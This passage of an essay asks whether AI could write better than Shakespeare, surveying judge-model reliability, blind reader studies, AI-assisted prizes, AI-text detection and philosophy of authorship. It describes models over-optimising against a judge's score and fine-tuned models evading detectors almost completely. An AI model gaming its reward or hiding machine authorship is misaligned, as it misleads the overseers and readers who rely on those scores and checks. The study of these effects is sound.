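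This is over-optimisation, which means pursuing a score so hard that it no longer measures what it was supposed to. It can also happen in training. *POLARIS* (Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to write stories, using a judge model's scores as the reward. Models rewarded for the merits on the judge's list wrote purple prose, so the researchers added a penalty for it. They also corrected for length, because very short stories scored too well by giving the judge fewer sentences to find fault with.

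The finished model was much better than the starting model, and blind readers agreed. But the judge also ranked it well above a model three times its size. By the usual formula for such ratings, its lead over the larger model on one set of prompts means it should win about 68 per cent of comparisons. On a different set, two blind readers preferred it in 51 per cent, a tie. The judge's scores led to real progress but seem to have exaggerated it.

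Programming makes these errors easier to measure, because tests show whether a program works. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) reports an experiment in which judges chose among 16 attempts at each task without a correct solution to compare them with. Several judges accepted far too many faulty programs. Changing one word of the instructions switched some judges from rejecting too many programs to accepting too many.

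The wording of the question can matter as much for stories. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) showed small judge models a story beside the same words in random order. One model chose the real story 88 per cent of the time when asked which was better, but chose the scrambled words 87 per cent of the time when asked which was more creative. Anyone who used that model to pick the most creative of a million drafts would probably get gibberish.

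Some evidence points the other way. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), judges chose among 4 to 40 answers to each question. The gain over a single answer grew from 7.8 points with four answers to 17.2 with forty. That is a 2.2-fold increase, close to the 2.1-fold increase a normal distribution predicts, so there was no sign of over-optimisation. But another model graded the chosen answers, and it may have shared the judges' mistakes. Forty answers are also very unlikely to include a one-in-100,000 fluke.

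### Do judges prefer writing like their own?

A judge that prefers typical AI prose would pick the most ordinary of a million drafts. Nik Khah and Bahreini cite earlier studies that found AI judges favour their own writing, writing by related models, and text they find easy to predict. *LLM Review* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, when acting as judge, gave its highest scores to its own stories, although they scored lower on simpler measures of novelty. Xia and colleagues found that existing judges were much worse at picking the preferred story when it was by a human and the others were by AI.

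Rajendhran and colleagues report weak evidence against self-preference. Gemini 3 Flash, which produced their rankings, placed its own stories below those of their small model. The evidence is weak because they had trained the small model on Gemini 3 Flash's scores, so it had learned to write stories that Gemini 3 Flash scored highly.

One suspected cause is post-training, which makes a model's writing more predictable and might also make the model prefer predictable writing. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested this by following two families of small models through their training. The writing did become more predictable. Measured by an outside model, one family's stories became about 24 per cent less surprising per token. But the models' preference for predictable stories hardly changed. Even when two stories differed widely in predictability, the data ruled out an increase in that preference of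 more than about five percentage points. Each model judged only the other family's stories, so the experiment didn't test whether models favour their own.

Adding more judges won't correct a bias they all share. Ten judges with an r of 0.66 and independent errors would together reach 0.94. If half the variance in their errors were common to all of them, they would reach only 0.76, and adding more judges could never raise that above 0.78. *LitReview Arena* (2026), a study of AI-written literature reviews, found that two judge models agreed with each other over 70 per cent of the time on every quality it measured, even those on which they often disagreed with experts. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) cites work showing that combining several judges reduces over-optimisation but doesn't eliminate it.

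### Proof checkers and human readers

A proof checker almost never accepts a false proof, so making more attempts keeps improving the chance of finding a correct one. Suppose one attempt in a million at some theorem is correct. A million attempts have a 63 per cent chance of including a correct proof, ten million are almost certain to, and the checker will identify it. If the checker wrongly accepted one bad attempt in a thousand, it would accept about a thousand false proofs for every correct one, however many attempts were made. The reliability of proof checkers is a large part of why heavy search has worked so well for AI in mathematics.

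Chen and colleagues asked judges to decide whether long pieces of reasoning had reached the right answer. The judges were correct 55 per cent of the time on their own and 82 per cent when they also had the correct answer. A judge deciding whether a new tragedy is better than *Hamlet* has no correct answer to check against.

However, a human reader could make the final choice instead of a judge model. If a model with an r of 0.66 cut a million plays to a hundred, those would average about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean. A reader with perfect taste could expect to find one among them at about 4.5, compared with 3.2 if the model chose alone and 4.9 if a perfect judge chose from all million. Reading the hundred plays would take 300 hours. The reader would also provide some protection against flukes, since they could reject the ten plays with irresistible closing speeches and still have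 ninety others. With a billion drafts, though, there would be ten thousand such plays, and they would fill the whole shortlist. Real readers have imperfect taste, so 4.5 is the most this method could be expected to achieve.

### Was the greatest writer born in 1564?

The same arithmetic applies to human writers. In a 2012 blog post, Sam Bankman-Fried, who later founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and went to prison for fraud, argued that Shakespeare was unlikely to be the greatest writer because so few people could write in his time. He guessed that about ten million people were literate then, compared with more than a billion in the West today. If every literate person is equally likely to be the greatest writer, the chance that the greatest lived in Shakespeare's time is about 1 per cent.

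On the same assumptions, the best of ten million people would be 5.3 standard deviations above the mean and the best of a billion 6.1, so a hundred times as many people adds only 0.8 of a standard deviation. The argument therefore makes it very likely that somebody has been better than Shakespeare, but it gives no reason to expect anybody far better.

The argument's main weakness is that this difference is small, so an equally small advantage in circumstances would cancel it. If conditions in Shakespeare's time raised the average literate person's ability as a playwright by 0.8 of a standard deviation, the two groups would be about equally likely to produce the best playwright. London's theatres constantly needed new plays, and their audiences were used to listening to verse. Christopher Marlowe, another great tragedian of the period, was born in the same year as Shakespeare. Aeschylus, Sophocles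 and Euripides all wrote for Athens within a century. Such clusters would be extremely unlikely if great playwrights were spread evenly among everyone who could read.

Literate people may be the wrong group to count. Hardly anyone now tries to make a living writing tragedies in verse, and people with the talent for it may be writing novels, television or software. This reply does more to support the claim that Shakespeare was the greatest playwright than the claim that he was the greatest writer of any kind.

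Another reply is that Bankman-Fried gave only a prior, the probability before looking at the evidence. Any particular lottery ticket is very unlikely to win, but checking the numbers can show that it did. Readers have had four centuries to compare Shakespeare with his rivals. Suppose the prior probability that the greatest writer came from Shakespeare's time is 1 per cent, and the evidence from that comparison is a hundred times as likely if this is true as if it is false. The probability then rises to about 50 per cent.

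But nobody can check how good a writer is the way they can check a lottery ticket. If two writers were 0.8 of a standard deviation apart, a critic as reliable as the trained judge in LitBench would prefer the better one only about three times in four, and fame would influence many critics before they began to read. If Bankman-Fried was right, somebody has probably written better than Shakespeare already, and people have either not noticed or not agreed. They could respond the same way to a machine that wrote better than Shakespeare.

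## What blind readings and prizes show

In one of the best-known blind tests, readers with no special knowledge of poetry gave a chatbot's imitations of ten well-known poets, including Shakespeare, higher average ratings than the real poems. They were also more likely to think that a person had written the imitations. Brian Porter and Edouard Machery of the University of Pittsburgh published the experiment in 2024, using poems written by ChatGPT 3.5, an early version of the chatbot. Creamer's *AI Poetry Rated Better Than Poems Written By Humans* lists the poets, who range from Geoffrey Chaucer to the contemporary American Dorothea Lasky.

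Porter and Machery suggested that the imitations were easier to understand. A poem by T. S. Eliot can take several readings to understand, and someone who reads it once may mistake its difficulty for incoherent computer writing. The ratings are averages over ten poets, so they don't show that Shakespeare lost. If the first impressions of people who rarely read poetry were the right test, a model that is now long obsolete would already have surpassed the great poets.

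### Trained writers against three models

In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) set a harder test. They recruited 28 writers. Nearly all were taking or had finished a Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the main American degree in creative writing, at a leading university, and several have since won major fellowships or signed with large publishers. Both the writers and the AI models had to write a passage of 200 to 450 words in the style of one of 50 acclaimed authors, such as Virginia Woolf, Cormac McCarthy and Han Kang.

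For each author, the researchers chose a published passage and described what happens in it. Three writers then imitated the author, using this description, 20 other extracts from the author's work and an account of the author's style. They were paid $75 a passage and had no deadline. The researchers gave the same instructions to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all models from 2024. This produced 150 pairs of passages with the same content, one by a person and one by a model.

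The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on the books of 30 of the authors, all living. They cut each book into short passages, had GPT-4o describe the content of each, and trained the model to turn the description back into the author's words. They left out the passage the model would later have to imitate. The fine-tuned models produced another 90 pairs.

The 28 writers were the expert judges, though none judged their own work, and 131 college-educated people recruited through a website were the lay judges. Nobody told them which passages were by AI. They chose the better-written passage in each pair and, with the author's original for comparison, the one closer to it in style. Three experts and five lay judges considered each pair, and each group's verdict was its majority choice.

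| Judges and models | AI passage better written | AI passage closer in style |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, prompted models | 17% | 28% |
| Lay judges, prompted models | 56% | 47% |
| Experts, fine-tuned models | 62% | 81% |
| Lay judges, fine-tuned models | 69% | 80% |

The experts preferred the human writing in 82.7 per cent of pairs when the models had only a prompt, but they preferred the AI writing in 62.2 per cent after fine-tuning.

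The reversal is large, but the experts' final preference for AI is modest. It amounts to 56 pairs out of 90, and judges with no preference would usually land between 40 and 60 per cent. Majority voting also makes a preference look stronger than it is. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, estimated that a single trained reader chose the fine-tuned model's writing 58 per cent of the time. Three independent judges who each did so would produce a majority for the AI in

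0.58³ + 3 × 0.58² × 0.42 ≈ 0.62

of the pairs. This companion paper uses the same design and also had 28 trained readers, so it is not an independent confirmation of the experts' verdict. It does add a larger group of 516 general readers, who chose the fine-tuned model's writing 70 per cent of the time.

With all readers counted together, the fine-tuned models won more than half the quality comparisons for 28 of the 30 authors, so the result doesn't depend on a few authors who are easy to imitate. The amount of text each author had published made little difference. Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words of raw text cost a median of $81 per author.

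Fine-tuning seems to have worked by removing habits that made the writing recognizable as AI. When the models had only a prompt, the more confidently a detection program identified a passage as AI, the less likely trained readers were to choose it. After fine-tuning, that relationship mostly disappeared. Cliché density explained only about 16 per cent of the relationship, so the trained readers must have disliked other things too.

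### Why trained and general readers disagree

Both groups read the same passages from the prompted models and reached opposite verdicts. The experts also agreed with one another more about writing quality than the lay judges did. Kappa, a measure of agreement, is 0 when judges agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. The experts' kappas for writing quality were 0.41 and 0.67, which correspond to agreement on about 70 and 84 per cent of pairs if both options are equally popular. On the same assumption, the lay judges' kappas across both questions, which ranged from 0.07 to 0.22, correspond to 54 to 61 per cent.

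One explanation is that the experts were better at perceiving quality. Another is that they had learned the same standards in similar writing programmes, and both may be true. The lay judges' overall preference can still be meaningful despite their low agreement, because a group can reliably favour one option even when its members differ widely.

The judges also had to explain their choices. Lay judges often praised passages for flowing well or being easy to follow. One complained about the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was famous for long sentences. The experts wrote more, quoted particular lines, and discussed how the narrator's point of view affected the meaning. But one expert said afterwards that readability had been their main criterion, and that they might have chosen the easier passage over the more unusual one.

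Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, looked for the same division in five earlier studies, which together included 1,471 texts and 101 readers. They measured 17 features of each text, including sentence length, variety of vocabulary and changes in emotional tone. For each reader, they trained a program to predict which of two texts that reader would prefer, then checked which features the program relied on. The readers fell into two groups. One group, mainly non-experts, gave the most weight to readability and rich language. The other, mostly experts, gave more weight to the development of themes, rhetorical variety and the movement of emotion through the story.

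This could explain why earlier studies seemed to contradict one another. Lay readers often preferred the AI's work, while critics ranked film synopses by the novelist Patricio Pron above GPT-4's and judged stories from *The New Yorker* more creative than those by several models. But each of the five studies used one kind of reader and its own texts, so some of the difference between lay readers and critics may come from what they read. Chakrabarty and Dhillon avoided this problem by giving both groups the same pairs.

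In the experiment, fine-tuning reduced the gap between experts and lay judges on writing quality from 39 percentage points to 7. Much of the disagreement seems to have been about habits of AI prose that trained readers notice and other people don't mind. Hume would have said the experts had more delicacy, but they objected to particular faults and mostly stopped objecting once those faults were gone.

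### Complete stories

A passage of 450 words has little room for a plot. *Bot or not*, by Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University (*Judgment and Decision Making*, 2026), used short stories instead. A summary in the Beijing newspaper 新京报, *国外一项研究显示，AI生成小说的沉浸感更受欢迎* (2026), describes the design. People wrote three stories, and an AI wrote its own version of each. Each of the 1,682 participants read one story. Half were correctly told whether a person or an AI had written it, and the other half were told the opposite. Each kind of story carried each label equally often, so the labels should not have favoured either kind overall.

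Readers gave the AI stories higher average ratings for quality and for how absorbing they were. About 280 people read each story, so these averages should be fairly precise, but three pairs are a small sample of fiction. If AI and human stories were equally good in general, the AI versions would still win all three pairs one time in eight. The AI also started from stories that people had already invented.

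The fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence ran an informal test with eight stories, some by AI and the rest by himself and other published authors. PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories* reports that 964 people voted. The AI stories had the higher average rating, and one came first. The voters chose to take part and knew that some stories were by AI, so they may not be typical readers, but their suspicion evidently didn't help the human authors.

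Readers can also rate a text highly without finding it original. Asano and Bastos, in *How Creative is AI writing?*, asked 58 people with backgrounds in creative writing to rank endings for 25 Japanese stories. Endings that a person and an AI wrote together ranked highest for quality and lowest for originality. A machine would presumably need to do well on both to surpass Shakespeare, and originality is the harder of the two because models tend to repeat the same ideas.

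AI writing has done worse in sales than in reader ratings. Holloway, in *AI-Generated Stories Outperform Human Writing in Reader Ratings*, describes a study by Chakrabarty of more than 14,000 self-published books, in which books with signs of AI writing sold less than human-written ones. Spending money on a book is a stronger sign of interest than choosing between two free passages. But people who publish AI books may spend less on covers and advertising. And if an AI book was good enough to show no signs of AI, the study would have counted it as human.

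### Prizewinners who used AI

A literary prize can work like a large blind reading by experts, especially if the judges don't see the authors' names. A machine-written story that won would have beaten hundreds of others. But most prizewinners known to have used AI did much of the writing themselves.

Yu's *Award-Winning AI Literature* lists such cases, several of them from Japan's Nikkei Hoshi Shinichi Literary Award, which accepts AI-assisted stories. In 2026 the organisers received 2,107 entries and counted 491 of them, or 23 per cent, as partly created by AI. Three of the four winners in the general division had used it. If AI made no difference to an entry's chances, at least three of four winners would come from that group only about 4 per cent of the time. This seems to suggest AI helped, but the grand prize went to a story whose author apparently used it only to name a disease.

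| Work | Prize | What the AI did |
|---|---|---|
| *Genome Tower*, by Shamizui | Hoshi grand prize, 2026 | Apparently only invented the name of a fictional disease |
| *Erinnerung*, by Rino Takinouchi | Hoshi excellence award, 2026 | Produced early material, which Takinouchi rewrote extensively |
| *Parallel Self-Mediation Co., Ltd.*, by En Shijima | Hoshi excellence award, 2026 | Did an unknown share; Shijima called the process more like "choosing" than "writing" |
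| *Sympathy Tower Tokyo*, by Rie Kudan | Akutagawa Prize, 2024 | Contributed to about one page of 143, in the replies of an AI character |
| *The Land of Machine Memories*, by Shen Yang | Second prize in a Chinese science fiction contest, 2023 | Wrote the prose, over 66 rounds of prompting |
| *Modest Skill "Tidying Up" Is the Strongest!* | AlphaPolis fantasy grand prize and readers' choice, 2025 | Wrote a large majority of the web novel, by its author's account |

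The Akutagawa is among Japan's most important literary prizes, but Kudan used AI for very little of the book. Shen's story was almost entirely machine-written, and the judges didn't know it. However, 17 other stories shared its second prize, and about 90 of roughly 200 entries won an award. The AlphaPolis novel is the strongest example because it was mostly machine-written and won both the main prize and the readers' vote. It shows that AI can help produce popular fantasy, which is well short of a great tragedy. The publisher later cancelled the printed edition.

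Kamome Ashizawa, the first writer to win a Hoshi prize with AI help, made 101 stories in three weeks before the 2022 award. A hundred were mostly machine-generated, but the one that won was mostly Ashizawa's own writing. Models have improved enormously since then, so this result doesn't show what they could win now.

### Disputed prizes

In three cases from 2026, nobody has established that AI wrote the winning text.

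The first dispute began in May, when people accused a writer of using AI for a story entered for the Commonwealth Short Story Prize. *Granta*, which had published the story, asked Claude whether AI had written it, and many people mocked the magazine for relying on a chatbot. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier models need only one text* that the accusation of misconduct did not stand and that the story later won the overall prize.

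"The Blue Fighter", by Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza, won the Caine Prize for African Writing. *The Atlantic* then reported that Pangram, a commercial detection program, had flagged almost the whole story as AI-generated. Kundizeza denied using AI and said the story drew on his family's experiences. The organisers opened a review but had not announced a finding by 21 October.

Thélyson Orélien's novel *C'était ça ou mourir* won the Prix du Roman Fnac in France. After allegations of AI use, the organisers of the Prix Goncourt, France's most famous literary prize, removed it from their longlist. On 21 October Orélien's publisher, Boréal, ended its relationship with him. An external review had reportedly found traces of AI in the data attached to the working files, but Boréal said it still didn't know how much AI Orélien had used. Orélien had denied that a machine wrote any of the sentences. Both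 accounts could be true, because such data may show that someone used an AI tool but not what the tool did.

If these accusations were true, they would be some of the best evidence that AI can write fiction good enough for expert judges, but so far none of the three cases shows this. They do show how much now depends on detection programs. In March 2026, for example, the publisher Hachette pulled the horror novel *Shy Girl* after claims that about 78 per cent of it was AI-generated.

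### How reliable is detection?

Readers are poor at telling whether a person or an AI wrote a story. In two further experiments at Villanova, with 905 people, readers guessed correctly about 40 per cent of the time in one and 52 per cent in the other, where chance would be 50. People who said they knew a lot about AI did better, but those who said they knew a lot about fiction did not. Lawrence's voters, as a group, were right about three stories, wrong about three and undecided on the other two.

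Programs are far better at identifying who or what wrote a text. Desai and colleagues gave leading AI models one text at a time, with no web access or samples for comparison, and asked who or what had written it. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and the latest version of Pangram each identified 97 per cent of fully AI-written texts. Of 9,687 English texts reliably known to be human-written, Gemini wrongly flagged one and Pangram none. This ability is recent: on a smaller sample, GPT-4o correctly identified the source of both the ideas and the prose only 27 per cent of the time, compared with 91 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2. *Granta* may therefore have used a reasonable method a few months before the models were good enough.

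A low error rate can still produce false accusations if a prize has many entries. Suppose that AI wrote 100 of 2,000 entries and a detector catches 97 of them. Even a perfect record on 9,687 texts is compatible with a true error rate of about 3 in 10,000, and at that rate the detector would wrongly flag at least one human entry in roughly half of such contests. Gemini flagged 0.5 per cent of a set of recent news articles that Pangram had classified as human. Some of the flagged articles may have been by AI, but if 0.5 per cent were the error rate for fiction, the detector would wrongly flag nine or ten human entries, or about one in eleven of all the entries it flagged.

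Detectors also have more trouble with mixed authorship, which is what many prize disputes are about. When a person had the ideas and an AI wrote or edited the prose, Claude Fable 5.2 classified it correctly only 81 per cent of the time. In the lightest of these edits, the AI changed a median of just 2 per cent of the words. Whether that much help should disqualify a novel is not something a detector can determine.

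Fine-tuning can hide AI writing from detectors almost completely. In the companion study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, Pangram identified 97 per cent of the passages from prompted models but only 3 per cent of those from fine-tuned ones. GPTZero identified 91 per cent of the first group and none of the second. Newer versions of these detectors may do better, but a detector that relies on the typical style of AI assistants has less evidence to use when fine-tuning has removed that style.

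Leading models can also often name the source of a text. Claude Opus 5.5 identified the right company for 98 per cent of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, though no model managed more than 35 per cent for the eight other developers in the test. It also named the author for 92 per cent of stories by writers it said it knew well, but for none of the 91 stories by writers it did not know. This ability would therefore not help a jury check whether a newcomer really wrote a story.

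These results also mean that in an experiment, an AI judge comparing a new play with one by a famous writer may recognise both authors, so hiding their names doesn't make the comparison blind. They show that late-2026 models still write in a recognisable manner, despite the ratings readers gave to older models. That doesn't make the writing bad, since people who know Dickens well can recognise his writing too.

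### Imitating a master and surpassing one

The best AI result in these experiments was a page in a famous author's style that trained readers slightly preferred to a good young writer's attempt at the same page. The model that wrote it dates from 2024, so current models may well do better. But the experiment gave the AI the content of the passage and another writer's style, whereas a great writer has to supply their own.

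One of the passages that the writers and models imitated comes from Marilynne Robinson's 1980 novel *Housekeeping*. Robinson wrote, "To crave and to have are as like as a thing and its shadow." The human imitation begins, "Sometimes I wonder about the difference between craving something and fulfillment." The fine-tuned model's version begins, "Craving and its indulgence are really one and the same thing." The AI's sentence is neater than the human writer's, and at least one expert and one lay judge preferred the AI's passage. But both imitations took their idea from Robinson and lost the image that makes it memorable.

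The judges never chose between the AI's writing and Robinson's. Chakrabarty and Dhillon left the original authors out of the contest because judges might have recognised their passages or found them online. Without that comparison, the result fits very different conclusions about how the AI compares with the original authors. Under the standard formula for paired choices, the AI's 58 per cent win rate against the trained writers gives it a lead of ln(0.58/0.42), or 0.32 points. If the original authors would beat the trained writers 90 per cent of the time, they would lead them by 2.2 points and beat the AI in about 87 per cent of comparisons. If they would beat the trained writers only 55 per cent of the time, the AI would be slightly ahead of them.

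Style matching has another limit as a test, because nothing can be closer to Robinson's style than Robinson's own writing. A model fine-tuned on English plays up to 1590 would have learned to write more plays like Thomas Kyd's and Christopher Marlowe's. *Hamlet* came about ten years later, and much of what people admire in it was not in the earlier plays.

Imitation can still be a step towards something better. Shakespeare learned a great deal from Marlowe, and many students in American writing programmes begin by copying authors they admire. A model that can already reproduce a style may only need to learn when to depart from it, although the evidence on originality is not encouraging.

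Researchers could make the missing comparison fairly easily, because 30 of the authors were alive when the study began. They could ask each one to write a new passage from a description that the models also receive. Judges would then be unable to find the human version online, and if they clearly preferred the AI's version, the AI would have beaten the author at a page of the author's own kind of writing. To test the claim about Shakespeare, researchers would have to let both sides choose their own subject and style and write something as long as a play.

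## Does great literature need a human author?

Suppose a machine wrote a play, and readers who did not know its origin clearly preferred it to *Hamlet*. Some sceptics would still deny that it was a greater work, because nobody had felt or meant any of it.

Geoffrey Jefferson, a Manchester neurosurgeon, gave the best-known version of this objection in a lecture on 9 June 1949. He would not accept that a machine equalled a brain until it could write a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt" and know that it had written it.

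Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, replied in 1950. He pointed out that if the only way to be sure a machine feels is to be the machine, then the only way to be sure another person feels is to be that person. People avoid the problem by politely assuming that everybody thinks. Turing proposed testing machines with something like an oral exam, which shows whether a student understands a subject or has learned it "parrot fashion". In his example, the examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in the machine's sonnet, and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, the machine replies that the phrase means a typical winter's day.

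Jefferson kept up his objections in *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (1952), a radio discussion with Turing and two other academics. Current language models can answer questions like these about their own poems, though Turing's answers were probably in their training data. Their answers are some evidence that they understand the poems and very little evidence that they feel anything.

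But Jefferson and Turing were arguing about whether machines think, not whether a sonnet written without emotion would be worse. Tolstoy's test of sincere feeling implies that it would be, but that test is hard to apply even to people. Readers love Shakespeare's sonnets even though nobody knows whether the young man in them existed.

### The text and the achievement

On one view of artistic value, only the text matters. If the words move and enlighten a good reader, their origin makes no difference. This fits the standard philosophical account of literary works, which the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as abstract structures of words.

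On another view, a work is also someone's achievement in a particular situation, and part of its value depends on what that person did. Defenders of this view usually point to forgery. In 1937 the scholar Abraham Bredius announced that he had found a Vermeer masterpiece, and a Rotterdam museum bought it. In 1945 Han van Meegeren confessed that he had painted it himself, and the painting's reputation collapsed.

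*Artistic Crimes*, by the philosopher Denis Dutton (1983), argues that admiring a work includes admiring a performance, which people can't do properly if they are wrong about what the performer did. A listener amazed by a pianist's speed on a recording, for example, will think again on learning that an engineer sped up the tape. Dutton applied this argument to forgers, whom he credited with a "special power to make the critic look ridiculous". A forged picture looks the same after the confession as before, so critics who stop praising it seem to have been admiring a famous name. But they can have a good reason to stop, because they were wrong about what the painter did. Van Meegeren painted his fake Vermeers well, but Vermeer had already developed the style.

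A model fine-tuned on one author's books is in a similar position to van Meegeren. But if its makers disclose what it is, its writing isn't a forgery, and critics can judge it as the kind of performance it is.

Two philosophers went further and identified the work with the act of making it. Gregory Currie holds that a work is a type of action, roughly the discovery of a certain structure by a certain route. David Davies holds that it is one particular action and that the text is only its product. If two writers independently reached the same words by the same route, Currie would count one work and Davies two. The encyclopedia article *Art, Ontology of* replies that paintings are particular objects, which people appreciate only partly for what they achieve. That seems right, but the achievement view only needs achievement to be part of the value.

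### The same words twice

In Jorge Luis Borges's 1939 story "Pierre Menard, Author of the *Quixote*", a modern French writer sets out to compose *Don Quixote* without copying it. He produces two chapters and part of a third, identical to Cervantes's word for word. The narrator, an admiring friend, thinks Menard's version is far richer. He takes Cervantes's description of history as the mother of truth to be conventional praise, but finds the same phrase a startling theory of truth when it comes from Menard, a contemporary of the philosopher William James. He also finds the Spanish natural for Cervantes but archaic and affected for Menard.

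The differences are real, even though Borges was making fun of critics. Two texts with the same words can't be the same work if one is archaic and the other isn't. The philosopher Peter Lamarque, whose argument the blog Aesthetics for Birds discusses, holds that any copy of those words could count as a copy of either man's work.

A defender of the text view could reply that some of a text's properties are relative to context. Currie (1998), in *Works and their histories*, explains this reply by comparison with velocity. A passenger walking through a train moves at one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the track, without contradiction. Similarly, a single text could be archaic relative to the 1930s and natural relative to 1605. But Currie warns that the reply is arbitrary without a principled way to tell which properties depend on context.

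Borges's story is weaker evidence that great literature needs a human author than it first appears. Everything the narrator finds in Menard's version comes from its date, its language and the books that preceded it. A machine's play would have all of these too. The story shows that a work's meaning depends on more than its words, but not that it has to depend on a person's feelings.

### Ten thousand choices

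In *Why A.I. Isn’t Going to Make Art*, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2024) argued that language models don't make art, for two reasons. The first is that art results from a great many choices. A writer makes about ten thousand choices in a ten-thousand-word story, whereas someone who types a hundred-word prompt makes about a hundred. The model has to make the rest, either by averaging what other writers have chosen, which is bland, or by mimicking one writer, which is derivative. Chiang thought the small choices matter as much as the large ones, and doubted that anyone could replace every sentence of a thriller with one that means the same thing and keep the book as entertaining.

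One reply is that the model makes choices too. It can choose a couplet's rhyme before it starts the line. It also does more than average other writers' choices, and the blandness of its writing may come from post-training instead. In *Why Ted Chiang was wrong*, Oliver (2024) agreed that AI was writing bad poetry but considered the cause a mystery, whereas Chiang blamed the nature of the technology. In a later experiment by Chakrabarty and Dhillon, trained readers slightly preferred a fine-tuned model's passages to those of young writers, though both sets were derivative.

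Chiang presumably means choices that somebody made for good artistic reasons. The number of choices can't be what matters, because a ten-thousand-word tax manual contains as many as a story of that length. It is much less clear whether a model has reasons for its choices than whether it makes them.

Another reply is that people can direct the machine and select from its output. Chiang accepts this for pictures. The film director Bennett Miller generated more than 100,000 images, revising them repeatedly, to get 20 for an exhibition, and Chiang thinks someone with such detailed control deserves to be called an artist. He finds it harder to imagine an equivalent for novels. In *The Incompatibilities Between Generative AI and Art* (Princeton's Center for Digital Humanities, 2025), he still found it hard to see how AI could help writers do good work, except perhaps in a small genre of writing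 about language models.

How much a person contributes by selecting text depends on how they select it. Choosing one play from a million takes only as much information as answering twenty yes-or-no questions, because 2²⁰ is about a million. Choosing each of 600 sentences from eight candidates takes 1,800 answers, three per sentence. By Chiang's standard, someone who picks the best of many finished plays therefore has little claim to be an author, and much less than someone who works through a story line by line.

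But some artists make hardly any small choices. Sherrie Levine photographed Walker Evans's photographs and exhibited the results as her own work. *Appropriation and Authorship in Contemporary Art* (Irvin, 2005) argues that such artists are authors because they bear ultimate responsibility for their objectives, whereas a forger's objectives come from the nature of forgery. By that test, a person who had a model write a tragedy for their own purposes might be its author without writing a line. A model that wrote one because a user asked would be more like the forger. A superintelligence that decided for itself to write a tragedy, and for what purpose, might count as its author.

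### Does anybody have to mean it?

Chiang's second reason is that language requires an intention to communicate, and ChatGPT "feels nothing and desires nothing". He compares art to an apology. "I'm sorry" is unoriginal, but it has value when the speaker means it. An apology from a program that felt no regret would have no value, however well worded.

Some literature does depend on who wrote it. Binjamin Wilkomirski's *Fragments*, published as a memoir of a childhood in Nazi camps, won several prizes in the 1990s. When investigators found that he had spent the war in Switzerland, publishers withdrew the book, although the text hadn't changed. A machine's memoir would have the same problem, and its love poems might too.

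Plays are less like apologies. Every line in *Hamlet* belongs to a character rather than to Shakespeare, and scholars have never agreed about what he personally believed. Readers also admire *Beowulf* and *Sir Gawain and the Green Knight* without knowing who wrote them. A defender of the achievement view can reply that these readers still assume a person did, and would be shaken to learn otherwise. That is probably true, but if readers need only a vague belief that somebody wrote the poem, what they learn from it must come almost entirely from the text.

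### Telling readers that an AI wrote it

Researchers can test how much this belief matters by giving people the same text with different labels. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, by Raj, Berg and Seamans, reports 16 such experiments, run with 27,491 participants between March 2023 and June 2024. Telling participants that AI was involved lowered their ratings by an average of 6.2 per cent, according to *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*, a summary from Berg's business school, Michigan Ross.

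ChatGPT did write most of the texts, but the study's *Online Appendix* describes an experiment with five prizewinning stories by human writers from 2018 to 2022. Calling a story AI-written reduced its appeal by 0.393 points, and saying a person had written it with AI reduced it by 0.390. Asking readers to judge objective quality instead of artistry made no clear difference. Giving the AI a name, a gender and a picture increased the penalty in one experiment, but two attempts to repeat that result failed.

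A smaller experiment found a drop in ratings close to the one Raj and colleagues found, but it was not statistically significant. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) showed 254 people one of two very short stories by Claude. On a seven-point scale, the average rating was 4.72 when the label named a human author and 4.52 when it named Claude. That is a drop of about 4 per cent, but with so few readers the margin of error was more than 0.4 points either way. Stories with no label had the lowest average rating, 4.37.

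The label had a much larger effect on how long readers thought the story had taken to write. They typically guessed 148 minutes for the human and 6 for the AI. People who guessed a longer time tended to enjoy the story more, even among those who knew it was by AI. They may have valued the effort, or assumed that anything they enjoyed must have taken a long time.

In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) tested the effect on a narrower question. Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* tells the same trivial story about a bus passenger in 99 styles. The researchers took 30 of them in English translation and had GPT-4 write its own versions. Then 556 people and 13 AI models chose which version better matched each style. Some saw no author labels, some saw correct ones, and some saw them swapped.

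| Share choosing GPT-4's version | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
| AI judges | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |

Swapping the labels moved people's choices by 13.7 percentage points and the AI judges' by 34.3. Claude Sonnet 4 praised Queneau's invented words in the science fiction version when the labels were true, but called them excessive when they were attributed to an AI. Another exercise bans the letter "e", which GPT-4's attempt used nine times. Only 6 of 33 people chose that attempt when it was labelled as Queneau's, compared with 12 of 31 when it was labelled correctly. Among the AI judges, its share rose from 29 per cent under the true label to 64 per cent under Queneau's name. People may resist labels better when they can check the work against a rule, though these groups were small.

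The figure for people probably overstates their bias against AI, because the researchers put Queneau's name on the human version, and he is famous. They also tried the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored" and found a similar bias, but only in AI judges.

### Prejudice or part of the value?

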